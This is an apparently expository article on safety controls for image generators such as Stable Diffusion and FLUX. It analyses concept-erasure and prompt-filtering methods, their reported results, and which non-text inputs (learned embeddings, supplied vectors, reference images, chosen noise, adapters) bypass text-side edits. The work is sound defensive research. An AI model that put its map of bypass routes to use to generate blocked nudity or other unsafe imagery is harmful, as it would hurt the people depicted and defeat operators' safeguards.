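# Safety controls on the text input of image generators, and the routes that bypass them

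## How a text-to-image system is built and where a safeguard can sit

A text-to-image model is a program that produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Stable Diffusion, first released publicly in August 2022, spread the technique widely because anyone could download and run it. Newer families such as FLUX and Qwen-Image work on related principles. These models can draw nearly anything, including pornography, gore and close imitations of a living artist's style, so developers and researchers add safeguards, which here means any changes or checks meant to stop a model from producing a given kind of image.

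Many safeguards act on the text prompt. Some block it, and others alter the part of the model that turns it into instructions for drawing. But the same models also accept reference photographs, half-finished pictures and add-on files, and some of that input bypasses the altered part. How much this matters depends on how the model's parts connect.

### One prompt, start to finish

Most experiments in this field used Stable Diffusion 1.4 or a close relative. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the design. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures, and it produces a new picture when run repeatedly on pure noise. A latent diffusion model saves computation by doing all the denoising on a much smaller grid of numbers, called the latent. One network, the image encoder, shrinks a picture to this grid, and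 another expands the grid back to pixels. Rombach and colleagues tried shrinking each side of the picture by factors from 1 (no compression) to 32.

When someone types "a lighthouse in a storm", a tokenizer splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words), adds markers at the start and end, and pads the rest to a fixed length. A lookup table then supplies a vector for each token, called its embedding. The text encoder, a network that turns a prompt into the vectors that steer the image generator, mixes these embeddings so that the vector for "lighthouse" also reflects the words around it. Stable Diffusion's first versions use an encoder called CLIP ViT-L/14, which OpenAI had trained to match pictures with captions. CompVis, the Munich research group behind those versions, kept the encoder frozen, according to its model card for *stable diffusion v1 1*. Qi, Tang and colleagues (2025)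 found in *SafeGuider* that the vector at the end marker combines the meaning of the whole prompt, which makes it convenient to inspect.

The vectors now have to reach the denoiser, the network that turns noise into an image step by step. In Stable Diffusion 1.4 this is a U-Net, a network that processes the grid at several resolutions. It reads the prompt through cross-attention layers, each of which computes

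Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

with Q = W_Q · (image features), K = W_K · (prompt vectors) and V = W_V · (prompt vectors). The three W matrices are learned weights. Each location in the unfinished picture has a query, a row of Q, and each token has a key and a value, a row of K and a row of V. The product QKᵀ scores every location against every token. Dividing by √d, where d is the length of a key, keeps the scores in a workable range, and the softmax turns them into shares that add up to one. A location that scores high on "lighthouse" therefore receives mostly the value vector of "lighthouse". Roughly, the keys settle where a word acts and the values settle what it contributes. Saha, Anguluri and Gaur (2026), in *To Erase, or Not to Erase*, choose the values as the thing to edit for just this reason.

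The queries, Q, come from the picture in progress, so anything already visible in that picture is inside the denoiser without having gone through W_K or W_V. The text encoder and the weights W_K and W_V, which read the text, make up the text pathway.

Generation starts from random noise. At each step the denoiser predicts the noise in the current grid, and a scheduler subtracts part of it; Rombach and colleagues give 25 to 1,000 steps as the usual range for diffusion models of the time. A single prediction per step tends to follow the prompt only loosely. The standard remedy is classifier-free guidance, from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, which combines two predictions:

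e = e(x, empty) + s[e(x, c) − e(x, empty)]

Here x is the current noisy grid, c stands for the prompt vectors, and "empty" stands for an empty prompt. The denoiser predicts the noise e(x, c) with the prompt and e(x, empty) without it; the second is called the unconditional prediction. The guidance scale s multiplies the bracketed term, which is the difference the prompt makes. At s = 0 the prompt has no effect, and at s = 1 the unconditional prediction cancels out. Qi and colleagues give 7.5 as the typical setting. The result is then 7.5 times the prompted prediction minus 6.5 times the unconditional one, which moves the image past the prompted prediction and further from what the model would have drawn without a prompt.

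One network can make both predictions because Ho and Salimans randomly blank out the condition during training, so the network learns to denoise with and without a condition. (They write the formula as (1 + w)e(x, c) − w·e(x, empty), which is equivalent with s = 1 + w.) OpenAI's DALL-E 2, Google's Imagen and the Stable Diffusion series all adopted the method, as the textbook *Generative Models* (2026) recounts. This matters for safeguards because the denoiser can draw without any description, and every guided step uses this ability.

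After the last step, the image decoder turns the grid into pixels in a single pass. A safeguard may then check the output. Stable Diffusion's Safety Checker scans the finished picture and replaces it with a black image if it finds a violation. Qi and colleagues describe version 1.4 as released without built-in safety measures, but the file list of CompVis' *stable-diffusion-v1-4* includes a safety checker in its own folder, beside the text encoder, the U-Net and the autoencoder. The two descriptions are compatible if "built-in" means inside the generator, because the checker is a separate program that runs on the finished picture.

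### Other ways in

A typed prompt passes through all of these parts, while other inputs enter at a later point. The table shows the path each input takes in the Stable Diffusion 1.4 design.

| What enters | Where it joins | Through the text encoder? | Through the text-reading weights W_K and W_V? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed prompt | Tokenizer | Yes | Yes |
| Learned embedding | Just after the lookup table | Yes, apart from the table | Yes |
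| Vectors from another source | At the encoder's output | No | Yes |
| Image prompt through added attention layers | Beside the existing cross-attention | No | No |
| Chosen starting noise | Before the first step | No | No |
| Partly finished image | Partway through the steps | No | No |
| Changed weights | Any part of the model | May alter or replace it | May alter or replace them |

A learned embedding is a vector fitted to example images, usually by textual inversion, and used in place of a word. It needs no entry in the vocabulary, so a list of forbidden words cannot match it. To close this gap, Saha and colleagues run textual inversion against their own edited model, look for vectors that still bring back the removed content, and widen the edit when they find one.

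Rombach and colleagues wanted a general mechanism, so they designed the denoiser to accept the output of any encoder that produces a sequence of vectors. They trained versions on class labels and layouts of objects as well as on text. Image-prompt adapters add their own attention weights, so that a reference image can steer the denoiser without using the text's weights.

The starting noise is normally random, but it can also be chosen to reproduce a given image. Latent inversion finds such noise by running the denoising process backwards. It is more common to start from a partly finished image. The software encodes an existing picture, adds some noise, and runs only the remaining denoising steps. *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) describes a successor to Stable Diffusion that does this routinely in a second stage, where a refiner sharpens the first model's output.

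The last row covers everything from adding an adapter (a small set of weights that changes what a model can do or what input it accepts) to retraining the whole network.

These answers are based only on how the components are connected. A prompt usually accompanies the other inputs, so an edited text pathway still has some influence on the result. Experiments are needed to determine how much of an unwanted picture gets through.

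### Where a safeguard can sit

The earliest place for a safeguard is the training data. Developers can remove unwanted pictures before training, as Stability AI did for Stable Diffusion 2.1. Qi and colleagues report that adversarial prompts could still make that version produce unsafe images, so the filtering was incomplete.

The next safeguard is a filter on the prompt, which works only if there is a prompt to check. OpenAI and Microsoft offer moderation services that classify text, and open-source classifiers do the same job. GuardT2I, a more elaborate filter, translates the text encoder's vectors back into ordinary language, which can expose a harmful prompt whose wording looks innocent.

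A safeguard can also sit at the text encoder. SafeGuider, built by Qi and colleagues, feeds the encoder's vector for the prompt's end marker into a small three-layer network that scores the prompt as safe or unsafe. If the prompt is unsafe, SafeGuider searches for token changes that make the score acceptable while keeping the harmless part of the meaning, so the user gets a picture instead of a refusal.

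The cross-attention weights sit one layer further in and are a common target of concept erasure, which means editing a trained model so that it no longer draws a chosen object, style, person or kind of content. Saha and colleagues identify the directions in the value vectors that belong to the unwanted content and project them away. The rest of the denoiser can also be edited. SafeGen, for example, alters the self-attention layers, where parts of the picture exchange information with each other and no text is present.

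Safeguards can act during denoising. Safe Latent Diffusion leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds a term to the guidance formula that pushes each step away from a list of unwanted concepts. In principle, a detector could also inspect the partly denoised image and stop the run. The last safeguard, the output check, examines the pixels of the finished image, regardless of how they were produced. It works only if it can recognise the unwanted content and if whoever operates the system runs it.

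Qi and colleagues divide these defences into internal ones, which change the model, and external ones, which filter its input or output. A defence's position in the system is more useful than this division for understanding bypasses. A prompt filter and an output check are both external, but a reference image bypasses the prompt filter, while the image generated from it still goes through the output check.

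### What has changed since Stable Diffusion 1.4

Image generators first used more text encoders, then larger ones. Podell and colleagues added a second encoder in SDXL. Stable Diffusion 3 uses three: two versions of CLIP and Google's language model T5 XXL (*Enhancing Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformer via Split-Text Conditioning*, 2025). More recent models tend to use one general-purpose language model instead. The encoder in CompVis' *stable-diffusion-v1-4* is a 492-megabyte file. The encoder folder in Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2-klein-4B*, a small open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter), takes up 8.05 gigabytes.

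The larger change is in the denoiser. Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, the Stable Diffusion 3 paper, argued against feeding a fixed text representation into the image network. They replaced the U-Net with a transformer that puts text tokens and image tokens into one sequence. Each kind keeps its own weights, but they meet in the attention step:

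Q = [X_text · W_Q,text ; X_image · W_Q,image]

and likewise for K and V, where X stands for the tokens' current vectors and the semicolon joins the two lists end to end. Text now attends to the image as well as the reverse, and the text vectors change from block to block. In Stable Diffusion 1.4 they stay the same throughout. Most leading models now use this joint design, according to *TIDE* (2026).

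Some designs merge the two streams completely. In *Z-Image* (2025), a 6-billion-parameter model with the language model Qwen3-4B as its encoder, text and image tokens each go through two small preparatory blocks and then through a 30-layer transformer that uses the same weights for both. FLUX.2 klein 4B is a mixture, with 5 blocks that keep separate weights and 20 that share them, according to the notes for mlx-community's converted copy, *FLUX.2 klein 4B bf16*.

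The model's architecture affects whether an older safeguard that edits text-reading weights can be reused. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, these weights are W_K and W_V in each cross-attention layer. Stable Diffusion 3 has a rough counterpart in its text-side matrices. A block with shared weights has no counterpart, because the same matrices process both text and image. Editing them might have a broader effect than editing cross-attention weights, or do more damage to everything else the model generates, and it isn't possible to tell which from the older experiments.

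Reference images, which required an adapter in Stable Diffusion 1.4, are also now a standard input. *DiTailed* (2026) explains that in joint-attention editing models, the input picture goes through the image encoder and its tokens join the sequence. FLUX 3 Image Klein, an open-weight model from October 2026, works in a similar way. According to NVIDIA (2026), it processes text, the noisy target and optional reference images in three separate streams, then combines them in joint attention. Only the text stream comes from the text encoder. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) gives a limit of ten reference images.

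### Hosted services and downloaded weights

The openings a person can use depend on who runs the model. A user of a hosted service sends requests to the operator's computers and has only the inputs that the operator offers. Black Forest Labs' *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (3 December 2026) describes a model that the public uses this way, through a web tool and a programming interface that accept text, several reference images and masks. Companies can also license the weights. A user of the hosted service cannot supply a learned embedding or choose the starting noise unless the operator allows it, and cannot switch off a check that runs on the operator's side.

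Someone who has the weights can use every row of the table and decide which checks run. This takes only modest equipment, since FLUX 3 Image Klein fits on a consumer graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory. Black Forest Labs also publishes a base version for further training, which has supported adapters since the first day.

The same model can be both hosted and downloadable, with different protection in each form. The card for Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 klein base 4B* mentions reducing risks in "our model checkpoints and hosted services", and protecting each is a separate task. NVIDIA's hosted version, *flux.2-klein-4b*, lists a guardrail model with its own licence. The downloadable copy from mlx-community consists of a transformer, a text encoder, an autoencoder and a tokenizer, with no guardrail.

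## What a change to the text pathway can and cannot constrain

Anyone who runs a downloaded model can switch off a separate safety checker, which is much of why researchers try to build safeguards into the weights. Several of the best-known methods change only the text pathway. SafeText and AdvUnlearn retrain the text encoder, UCE computes new values for the weights W_K and W_V, and ESD-x trains the cross-attention layers. Their designers report that the edited models mostly stop drawing the unwanted content when prompted for it.

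Each method has an objective, a formula for the quantity the edit should minimize. If you know the objective and which weights may change, you can work out much about the edit's effects before running any experiment, and identify some inputs that it cannot affect.

### SafeText

Hu, Jiang and Gong (2025), in *SafeText*, retrain the encoder on 30,000 safe and 30,000 unsafe prompts from Civitai, a site where people share prompts. Write τ for the original encoder, τ′ for the retrained one and p for a prompt. Training minimises

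L_u − λL_e

L_u = average distance between τ′(p) and τ(p) over the safe prompts

L_e = average distance between τ′(p) and τ(p) over the unsafe prompts

So safe prompts should keep their original vectors, and unsafe prompts should end up far from theirs. The weight of the second aim relative to the first is set by λ, normally 0.2.

The two averages use different measures of distance. For safe prompts, the measure is the straight-line distance between the old and new vectors, which is zero only if a vector keeps both its direction and its length. For unsafe prompts, it is minus the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between them. This is greatest at 90 degrees, so training turns an unsafe prompt's vector towards a right angle with its original direction. Hu and colleagues also tried turning vectors to point the opposite way, which worked less well.

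They explain the focus on angles with a test on the unedited model. They took prompt vectors from the original encoder, rotated some and lengthened others, with the same limit on the size of the change, and generated images from the results. At one limit, rotation removed 99.3% of the nude body parts that a detector had counted in images from unsafe prompts, while lengthening removed 35.7%. The test also illustrates that the picture depends directly on the vectors that reach the denoiser, whatever produced them.

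The objective doesn't specify a new direction for an unsafe prompt's vector. Any direction at right angles to the old one satisfies it, and Hu and colleagues rely on the likelihood that a vector far from an unsafe one is safe. The formula also leaves out the denoiser. They consider this an advantage because an unedited denoiser still draws harmless prompts well, but it can also still draw everything else it could before.

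### One objective, three sets of weights

Erased Stable Diffusion, or ESD, starts from the denoiser's own predictions. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, wanted a model that makes an image x less probable the better the concept c describes it:

P_new(x) ∝ P_old(x) / P_old(c | x)^η

The exponent η sets the strength of the erasure. Bayes' rule replaces P_old(c | x) with P_old(x | c) / P_old(x), apart from a constant. A diffusion model's noise prediction stands in for the gradient of the log probability, so the formula becomes a target for the prediction:

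target = e(x, empty) − η[e(x, c) − e(x, empty)]

This is the classifier-free guidance formula with the scale set to −η. At η = 1, the usual setting, the target is twice the unconditional prediction, minus the prompted prediction.

Training needs no pictures, only the name of the concept. The model under edit partly denoises an image for that name. A frozen copy of the original then makes both predictions for the half-finished image, and the training step moves the edited model's prompted prediction towards the target. ESD repeats this 1,000 times. When someone later uses the erased name with an ordinary guidance scale of 7.5, guidance multiplies the learned difference, so each step moves away from the concept 7.5 times as far as one unguided prediction would. (This assumes that the edit has left the unconditional prediction alone, which I come back to below only through the formulas.)

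The outcome depends on which weights the training may change. Cross-attention parameters "serve as a gateway to the prompt", in the words of Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, while other layers contribute to a concept whether or not the prompt mentions it. They compared two similar pictures of cars, generated from different prompts. Self-attention helped to form the car in both, but cross-attention's contribution depended on the word "car". They therefore offer two versions with the same objective. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u trains the denoiser's other layers and freezes cross-attention. (The UCE paper describes ESD-u the wrong way round in one place and correctly in another.)

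Applied to Van Gogh, ESD-x removed his style when the prompt named him and left other artists' styles mostly unchanged. ESD-u also removed traces of his style from many other artists' work. ESD-x was recommended for named styles and ESD-u for nudity, which often appears in images whose prompts never mention it. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) still describes the split in these terms. So ESD-x was designed to depend on the wording of the prompt.

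AdvUnlearn applies the ESD objective to the text encoder. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, add a search for the wording that currently defeats the edit. With e′ for the edited model's predictions, each round has two parts:

1. Find the altered prompt p\* for which e′(x, p\*) comes closest to the original model's prediction for the concept, within a limit on how much the prompt may change.
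2. Adjust the encoder to reduce the ESD loss at p\*, plus γ times the average of ‖e′(x, p) − e(x, p)‖² over harmless prompts p.

The γ term preserves ordinary pictures. It uses 243 prompts of the form "a photo of [object]", after a language model has removed any related to the erased concept. γ is 0.3 when erasing nudity and 0.5 when erasing styles and objects.

The search in part 1 adjusts a vector placed in front of the prompt, in the space of the encoder's input embeddings, so it isn't limited to real words. Learned embeddings are in the same space, so AdvUnlearn trains on inputs much closer to them than the real prompts SafeText trains on.

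Zhang and colleagues (2024) chose to train the encoder rather than the U-Net partly because it has fewer parameters and the same training gave weaker protection when applied to the U-Net. An edited encoder can also be reused in other models, and they moved one from Stable Diffusion 1.4 into version 1.5 and two community models without further training. The original encoder can likewise replace the edited one in a model that AdvUnlearn has protected.

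### UCE

Unified Concept Editing involves no training. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, treat each key or value matrix as a linear map and choose the new one that minimises

Σ_edit ‖W c_i − v_i‖² + Σ_keep ‖W c_j − W_old c_j‖²

Each c_i is the text vector of a concept to erase, and v_i is the output it should have after the edit. Each c_j is the text vector of a concept whose output should stay the same. To erase an artist's name, v_i can be the original output for a general word such as "art". To moderate nudity, v_i is the original output for an empty prompt. If a concept's name has several tokens, the edit lines up the last token of each phrase.

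Setting the derivative to zero gives the answer in one step:

W_new = (Σ_edit v_i c_iᵀ + Σ_keep W_old c_j c_jᵀ) · (Σ_edit c_i c_iᵀ + Σ_keep c_j c_jᵀ)⁻¹

The calculation takes less than a minute. The second bracket has an inverse only if the listed vectors together span the whole text space. A short list won't span it, so UCE also "keeps" one vector along each coordinate axis. *Empty SPACE* (2026) writes this safeguard as a separate third term. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) describes UCE as applicable to any architecture with linear cross-attention projections.

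The solution has a useful property. Every target v_i is itself an output of the old matrix, v_i = W_old c_i\*, where c_i\* is the text vector of the replacement. W_old is then a common factor, and the result simplifies to

W_new = W_old · T

where T depends only on the text vectors in the lists. If the edit uses the same lists for the keys and values of every cross-attention layer, T is the same throughout. The edited model's prediction for any text vectors c is then exactly the original model's prediction for Tc.

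UCE is therefore equivalent to transforming the text vectors just before they enter an unchanged denoiser. Unlike an encoder edit, UCE puts the transformation T in the denoiser's weights, so it applies to vectors from any source.

### What follows for other inputs

Editing the encoder changes the vectors for a prompt from τ(p) to τ′(p), but it doesn't change e(x, h), the denoiser's response to given vectors h. If h comes from another encoder or directly from a file, the safeguard has no effect. More training data or a harder search for p\* wouldn't help, since neither changes the denoiser. This applies to both AdvUnlearn, which used the denoiser during training, and SafeText, which didn't.

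A learned embedding is different because it enters earlier. *An Image is Worth One Word* (2022), which introduced textual inversion, fits the new word's vector while keeping both the encoder and the denoiser fixed. *Backdooring Textual Inversion for Concept Censorship* (2023) gives the formula, here in the notation used above:

v\* = the v that minimises the average of ‖ε − e(x, τ(y(v)))‖²

Here ε is the noise added to an example image, and y(v) is a prompt that contains the new word. The vector v is inside the encoder τ, which processes it together with the surrounding words, so an edited encoder can still affect a learned embedding.

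Whether it does so in the right way is less certain, because SafeText's training prompts contain only vectors from the lookup table, and a learned embedding can lie anywhere between or beyond them. The result also depends on which model someone used to fit the embedding. An embedding fitted on the original model was not fitted to the edited encoder, whereas fitting on the edited model takes the edit into account and may compensate for it. Testing only embeddings fitted on the original model could therefore make a safeguard look stronger than it is.

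Which inputs an edit covers also depends on where in the encoder it is made, so the name "UCE" alone isn't enough to identify them. In *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) applied UCE and their own method to FLUX by changing the encoders' embedding layers instead of the attention blocks. If "embedding layers" means the lookup table, as their description suggests, a learned embedding would enter after the edited layer and be unaffected by the edit.

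A change to the text pathway can affect the unconditional prediction, because the model encodes even an empty prompt as a set of vectors (the start and end markers and the padding). An encoder edit leaves the denoiser's weights unchanged, so the unconditional prediction changes only if the denoiser receives different vectors for the empty prompt. The edited encoder may produce slightly different ones. UCE replaces the empty prompt's vectors c_0 with Tc_0, which could be a small change or none. ESD-x alters the layers that read those vectors, so its unconditional prediction may drift, although its objective doesn't push the prediction in any particular direction.

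Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisualErase*, make the same criticism of training only on prompted predictions, and their alternative shows what a direct constraint looks like. They take pictures that contain the concept and make a matching copy of each without it. From each pair they calculate the noise prediction that would lead from a noisy version of the first picture to the second:

target = (noisy original − α · clean copy) / σ

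where α and σ are the proportions of picture and noise at that step. The loss then covers both predictions:

λ_c ‖e′(x, c) − target‖² + λ_u ‖e′(x, empty) − target‖²

For styles and celebrities, VisualErase updates self-attention as well as cross-attention, which takes its weight changes beyond the text pathway. Its loss also extends beyond that pathway. ESD-u also trains weights outside the text pathway, but its loss covers only the prompted prediction. The layers it trains still process the picture in every prediction, including the unconditional one.

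This matters most when someone starts from chosen noise or a half-finished picture and leaves the prompt empty. The two predictions in the guidance formula are then identical, so their difference is zero and the unconditional prediction controls every step. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) tests models edited with ESD and UCE on starting noise obtained by latent inversion.

Even then, cross-attention adds some mixture of value vectors, and an edited text pathway with a well-chosen prompt might steer a half-finished image away from the unwanted content.

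Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues wrote that their method "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". They were comparing it with a detachable filter, and an edit to the weights is harder to remove than a filter. As a general claim about ESD-x, however, the statement is too strong, because ESD-x leaves much of the denoiser unchanged.

### A UCE edit small enough to check by hand

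An edit can also fail for vectors that do pass through it. Suppose text vectors have three numbers, outputs have two, and W_old has the rows (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0). The vector (1, 0, 0) stands for the concept to erase, and (0, 1, 0) for its harmless replacement. The edit should give (1, 0, 0) the same output as (0, 1, 0), without changing the outputs of (0, 1, 0) and an apparently unrelated vector, (0, 0, 1).

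| Input | Old output | Requested output | New output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

The three inputs are unit vectors, so the second bracket in the solution is the identity matrix and the requested outputs become the columns of W_new. The rows of W_new are (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0). This matrix produces every requested output exactly, so the objective is zero, the best possible value. Yet the input (0, 0, 1) still yields (1, 0), the output the edit was supposed to remove.

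The objective has terms for particular inputs but none for the output (1, 0) itself. Here the preservation term requires the leftover route to stay open. Zhang and colleagues (2026) make preservation stricter by changing W in a way that doesn't affect any preserved vector or combination of preserved vectors. This protects ordinary pictures, but it would equally protect a combination that leads to the removed output.

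The result depends on W_old. If its rows are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the same edit changes them to (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), and no input can then produce (1, 0). UCE can remove an output completely if the erased direction was the only way to produce it.

One possible repair is to find the leftover routes and redirect them too. *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) presents RECE, a method that derives vectors that may still represent the erased content and aligns them with harmless concepts. In the small example, redirecting (0, 0, 1) to (0, 1) gives the rows (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1), which closes the route. But (0, 0, 1) no longer produces its old output, so any innocent use that relied on that output is lost too. RECE includes a term to limit this kind of damage.

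The example leaves out several things that matter in a real model:

- **Conflicts between requests.** Real text vectors overlap, so the formula finds a compromise. Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove that if a preserved vector overlaps enough with the erased one, by a measure they define, its output must change by at least a fixed fraction of the change to the erased concept's output.
- **The extra vectors along the axes.** Adding these to the example at full weight gives the erased input the output (½, ½), halfway between old and new. A smaller weight leaves less of the old output.
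- **Context.** A word's vector depends on its position and on the words around it. An edit calculated for one version of the vector applies only approximately to the others.
- **The rest of the network.** An output here is a pair of numbers. In a real model, keys and values from many layers pass through nonlinear steps before there is a picture, and one text vector has to work in all of these layers at once. (Because UCE uses the same T in each layer, this is less of an obstacle than it sounds.)
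- **What the encoder can produce.** Perhaps no typed prompt gives anything like (0, 0, 1). Someone who supplies vectors directly doesn't have that limitation.

The example proves that an edit can score perfectly on UCE's objective and still leave a route to the concept. It can't show how common such routes are in Stable Diffusion. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) distinguishes methods that avoid a concept from methods that remove it, and only experiments can show which a given edit has done.

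### Predictions for each route

The table applies this reasoning to the Stable Diffusion 1.4 design. "No" is the stronger entry because an edit can't affect an input that never reaches it. "Yes" means only that the edit might work. ESD-x has its own column because it trains the whole cross-attention layer, including W_Q, which takes image features as input, so it can also change how the denoiser handles those features.

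| Does the input pass through the edit? | SafeText, AdvUnlearn (encoder) | UCE (W_K and W_V) | ESD-x (cross-attention) | ESD-u (other denoiser layers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed prompt | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Learned embedding | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vectors supplied after the encoder | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prompt through a replacement encoder | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Image prompt through added attention layers | No, only the text beside it | No, only the text beside it | Partly, through W_Q | Yes |
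| Chosen starting noise | No, only the text beside it | No, only the text beside it | Partly, through W_Q | Yes |
| Partly finished image | No, only the text beside it | No, only the text beside it | Partly, through W_Q | Yes |
| Adapter or further training in the denoiser | Prompts still do | Yes, unless the new weights cancel the edit | Yes, unless the new weights cancel the edit | Yes, unless the new weights cancel the edit |

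## How text-side safeguards perform on text prompts

Every safeguard in the table above can act on a typed prompt. The best text-side safeguards removed nearly all the nudity from the images in their designers' tests, even when a program had optimised the prompts to get past safeguards.

### SafeText on seven sets of prompts

Hu and colleagues tested SafeText on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with four sets of unsafe prompts. The first has 1,000 prompts from Civitai that were not used in training. The second has 229 prompts from I2P, a public collection meant to provoke inappropriate images. I2P includes many harmless prompts, so they kept only those that GPT-4o judged unsafe. The other two sets each have 1,000 captions that a captioning model wrote for sexual images. They also made 200 optimised prompts with each of three published programs, SneakyPrompt, Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion, which rewrite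 an unsafe prompt to get past a safeguard. The rewritten prompts may read as nonsense.

To test SafeText, researchers generated two images for each prompt from the same random seed, one before the edit and one after. NudeNet, a widely used nudity detector, counted the exposed body parts in both. The removal rate is 1 minus the average ratio of the count after the edit to the count before it. The researchers compared SafeText with six other methods, including MACE, which edits the cross-attention layers through small added matrices.

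| Method | Nudity removed, four unsafe sets | Nudity removed, three optimised sets | Change to harmless images (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 (filtered training data) | 63.9–78.0% | 54.5–78.7% | 0.640–0.669 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 59.6–74.1% | 60.3–67.0% | 0.572–0.601 |
| ESD | 79.6–86.7% | 68.4–85.1% | 0.502–0.510 |
| MACE | 88.9–90.8% | 86.6–95.5% | 0.522–0.642 |
| SafeGen | 88.6–97.9% | 95.1–98.6% | 0.581–0.620 |
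| AdvUnlearn | 88.8–97.2% | 92.5–99.7% | 0.512–0.669 |
| SafeText | 98.7–99.4% | 98.4–100% | 0.206–0.218 |

SafeText has the highest removal rate on all seven sets, although AdvUnlearn and SafeGen come close on some. Its lead is larger on harmless prompts, as measured by LPIPS, which compares two pictures using features that a neural network extracts. A score of 0 means no difference. SafeText's scores are less than half of those of ESD, the next best, so someone who asks for sheep crossing a road gets much the same picture as before.

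LPIPS gives better scores to more similar pictures, though, and a safeguard can change a picture without making it worse. Stable Diffusion 2.1 is a separate model, so its pictures would differ from version 1.4's even without a safeguard.

The removal rate can also understate failures, because it counts exposed body parts rather than images. An image that keeps one exposed body part out of four counts as 75% removed, though most people would call it a failure. If every failure were like that, a removal rate of 98.7% would mean that about 5% of the images still contained nudity.

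Hu and colleagues also applied SafeText to five other models, including SDXL, and removal across the five ranged from 90.2% to 99.8%. All the figures above come from SafeText's designers. Xiang and colleagues did not include SafeText when they compared their own erasure method with ten others in 2026.

### What adversarial training adds

Zhang and colleagues ran a harder test of their method, AdvUnlearn, using UnlearnDiffAtk, a program that searches for wording that makes an edited model draw the erased content. This search differs from the one used in AdvUnlearn's training. With nudity prompts, the attack succeeded every time on the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, 73.24% of the time on ESD and 21.13% on AdvUnlearn. Its success rate for Van Gogh's style was 36% on ESD and 2% on AdvUnlearn, and for churches it was 60% and 6%.

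Erasing nudity also made ordinary pictures worse. Zhang and colleagues generated 10,000 images from everyday captions in COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. They measured FID, which compares generated images as a group with real ones (lower is better), and the CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its caption. After nudity erasure, FID rose from 16.7 to 19.34 and the CLIP score fell from 0.311 to 0.290. ESD's figures were 18.18 and 0.302. Erasing Van Gogh raised FID only to 16.96, so the loss of quality depends heavily on the concept.

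AdvUnlearn had a much lower FID, which indicates better image quality, than two alternatives. When Zhang and colleagues added adversarial training to ESD without a term to protect harmless prompts, FID reached 26.48. SalUn, a rival method, resisted the search for adversarial prompts better than AdvUnlearn, but its FID was 33.62.

Xiang and colleagues found a similar loss of quality when they retested AdvUnlearn on 30,000 COCO captions. FID rose from 14.0 to 15.4, and the CLIP score (multiplied by 100) fell from 26.6 to 24.1.

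Adversarial training works better on some kinds of prompts than others. In Hu and colleagues' comparison, AdvUnlearn, which uses this training, removed 99.7% of nudity on the Ring-A-Bell prompts but only 88.8% on a set of short, plain captions.

### Classifying or steering the prompt's vectors

SafeGuider does not change the model's weights. Qi and colleagues trained its classifier on the end-marker vectors of about 16,000 prompts and tested it on six sets of sexual prompts. It missed between 0.01% and 5.48% of them, with the highest rate on I2P, which was not part of the training data. OpenAI's moderation service missed 91% of the same I2P prompts. Many of them imply nudity without naming it, which may help explain the high rate. GuardT2I missed about 25%, and it also refused between 48% and 73% of harmless captions, while SafeGuider flagged less than 1% of those captions.

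The complete system, including the rewriting step, removed between 81.71% and 93.32% of the nudity that NudeNet counted on the six sets. An operator who values safety over giving every user a picture could skip the rewriting and refuse any prompt the classifier flags.

SafeGuider also works with other encoders. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, which uses a larger version of CLIP, it cut the success rate of I2P's sexual prompts from 60.26% to 5.37%. On FLUX.1, which has both a CLIP encoder and T5-XXL, the rate fell from 64.55% to 6.44%, and the CLIP score on harmless captions did not change. Qi and colleagues had to retrain the classifier for T5, so a new encoder may need a new classifier. They did not test the general-purpose language models that newer generators use as encoders.

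Other methods steer the vectors while the picture is forming. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SafeRedir*, run a detector at every denoising step. If it finds the current state unsafe, a second network shifts each token's vector p:

p_new = p + α · ‖p‖ · d

Here d is a learned direction towards safe content, α is a strength between 0 and 1, and ‖p‖ is the length of p. A learned mask limits the change to the tokens that carry the unwanted meaning.

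SafeRedir's detector uses the partly denoised image and the step number as well as the prompt, which makes it more accurate. On MMA-Diffusion prompts, a text-only detector was right 51.68% of the time, averaged over the denoising steps, compared with 74.72% for a detector with all three inputs. SafeRedir intervenes if the detector flags a prompt at even one step. The text-only detector flagged 93.50% of the prompts at least once, and the detector with all three inputs flagged 99.60%.

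*DTVI* (Tan, Wang and Wang, 2026) retested SafeRedir with a vision-language model as the judge. SafeRedir reduced the number of unsafe images by an average of 89.15% over four sets of sexual prompts, and barely changed pictures from COCO captions (LPIPS 0.10). The paper's own method, also called DTVI, steers every prompt, safe or not. Steering the text alone reduced unsafe images by an average of 54.19% over three sets, and adding a second intervention inside the denoiser raised this to 92.99%. Steering the text alone also had an LPIPS of 0.40 on harmless captions, so intervening on text vectors can change harmless pictures considerably.

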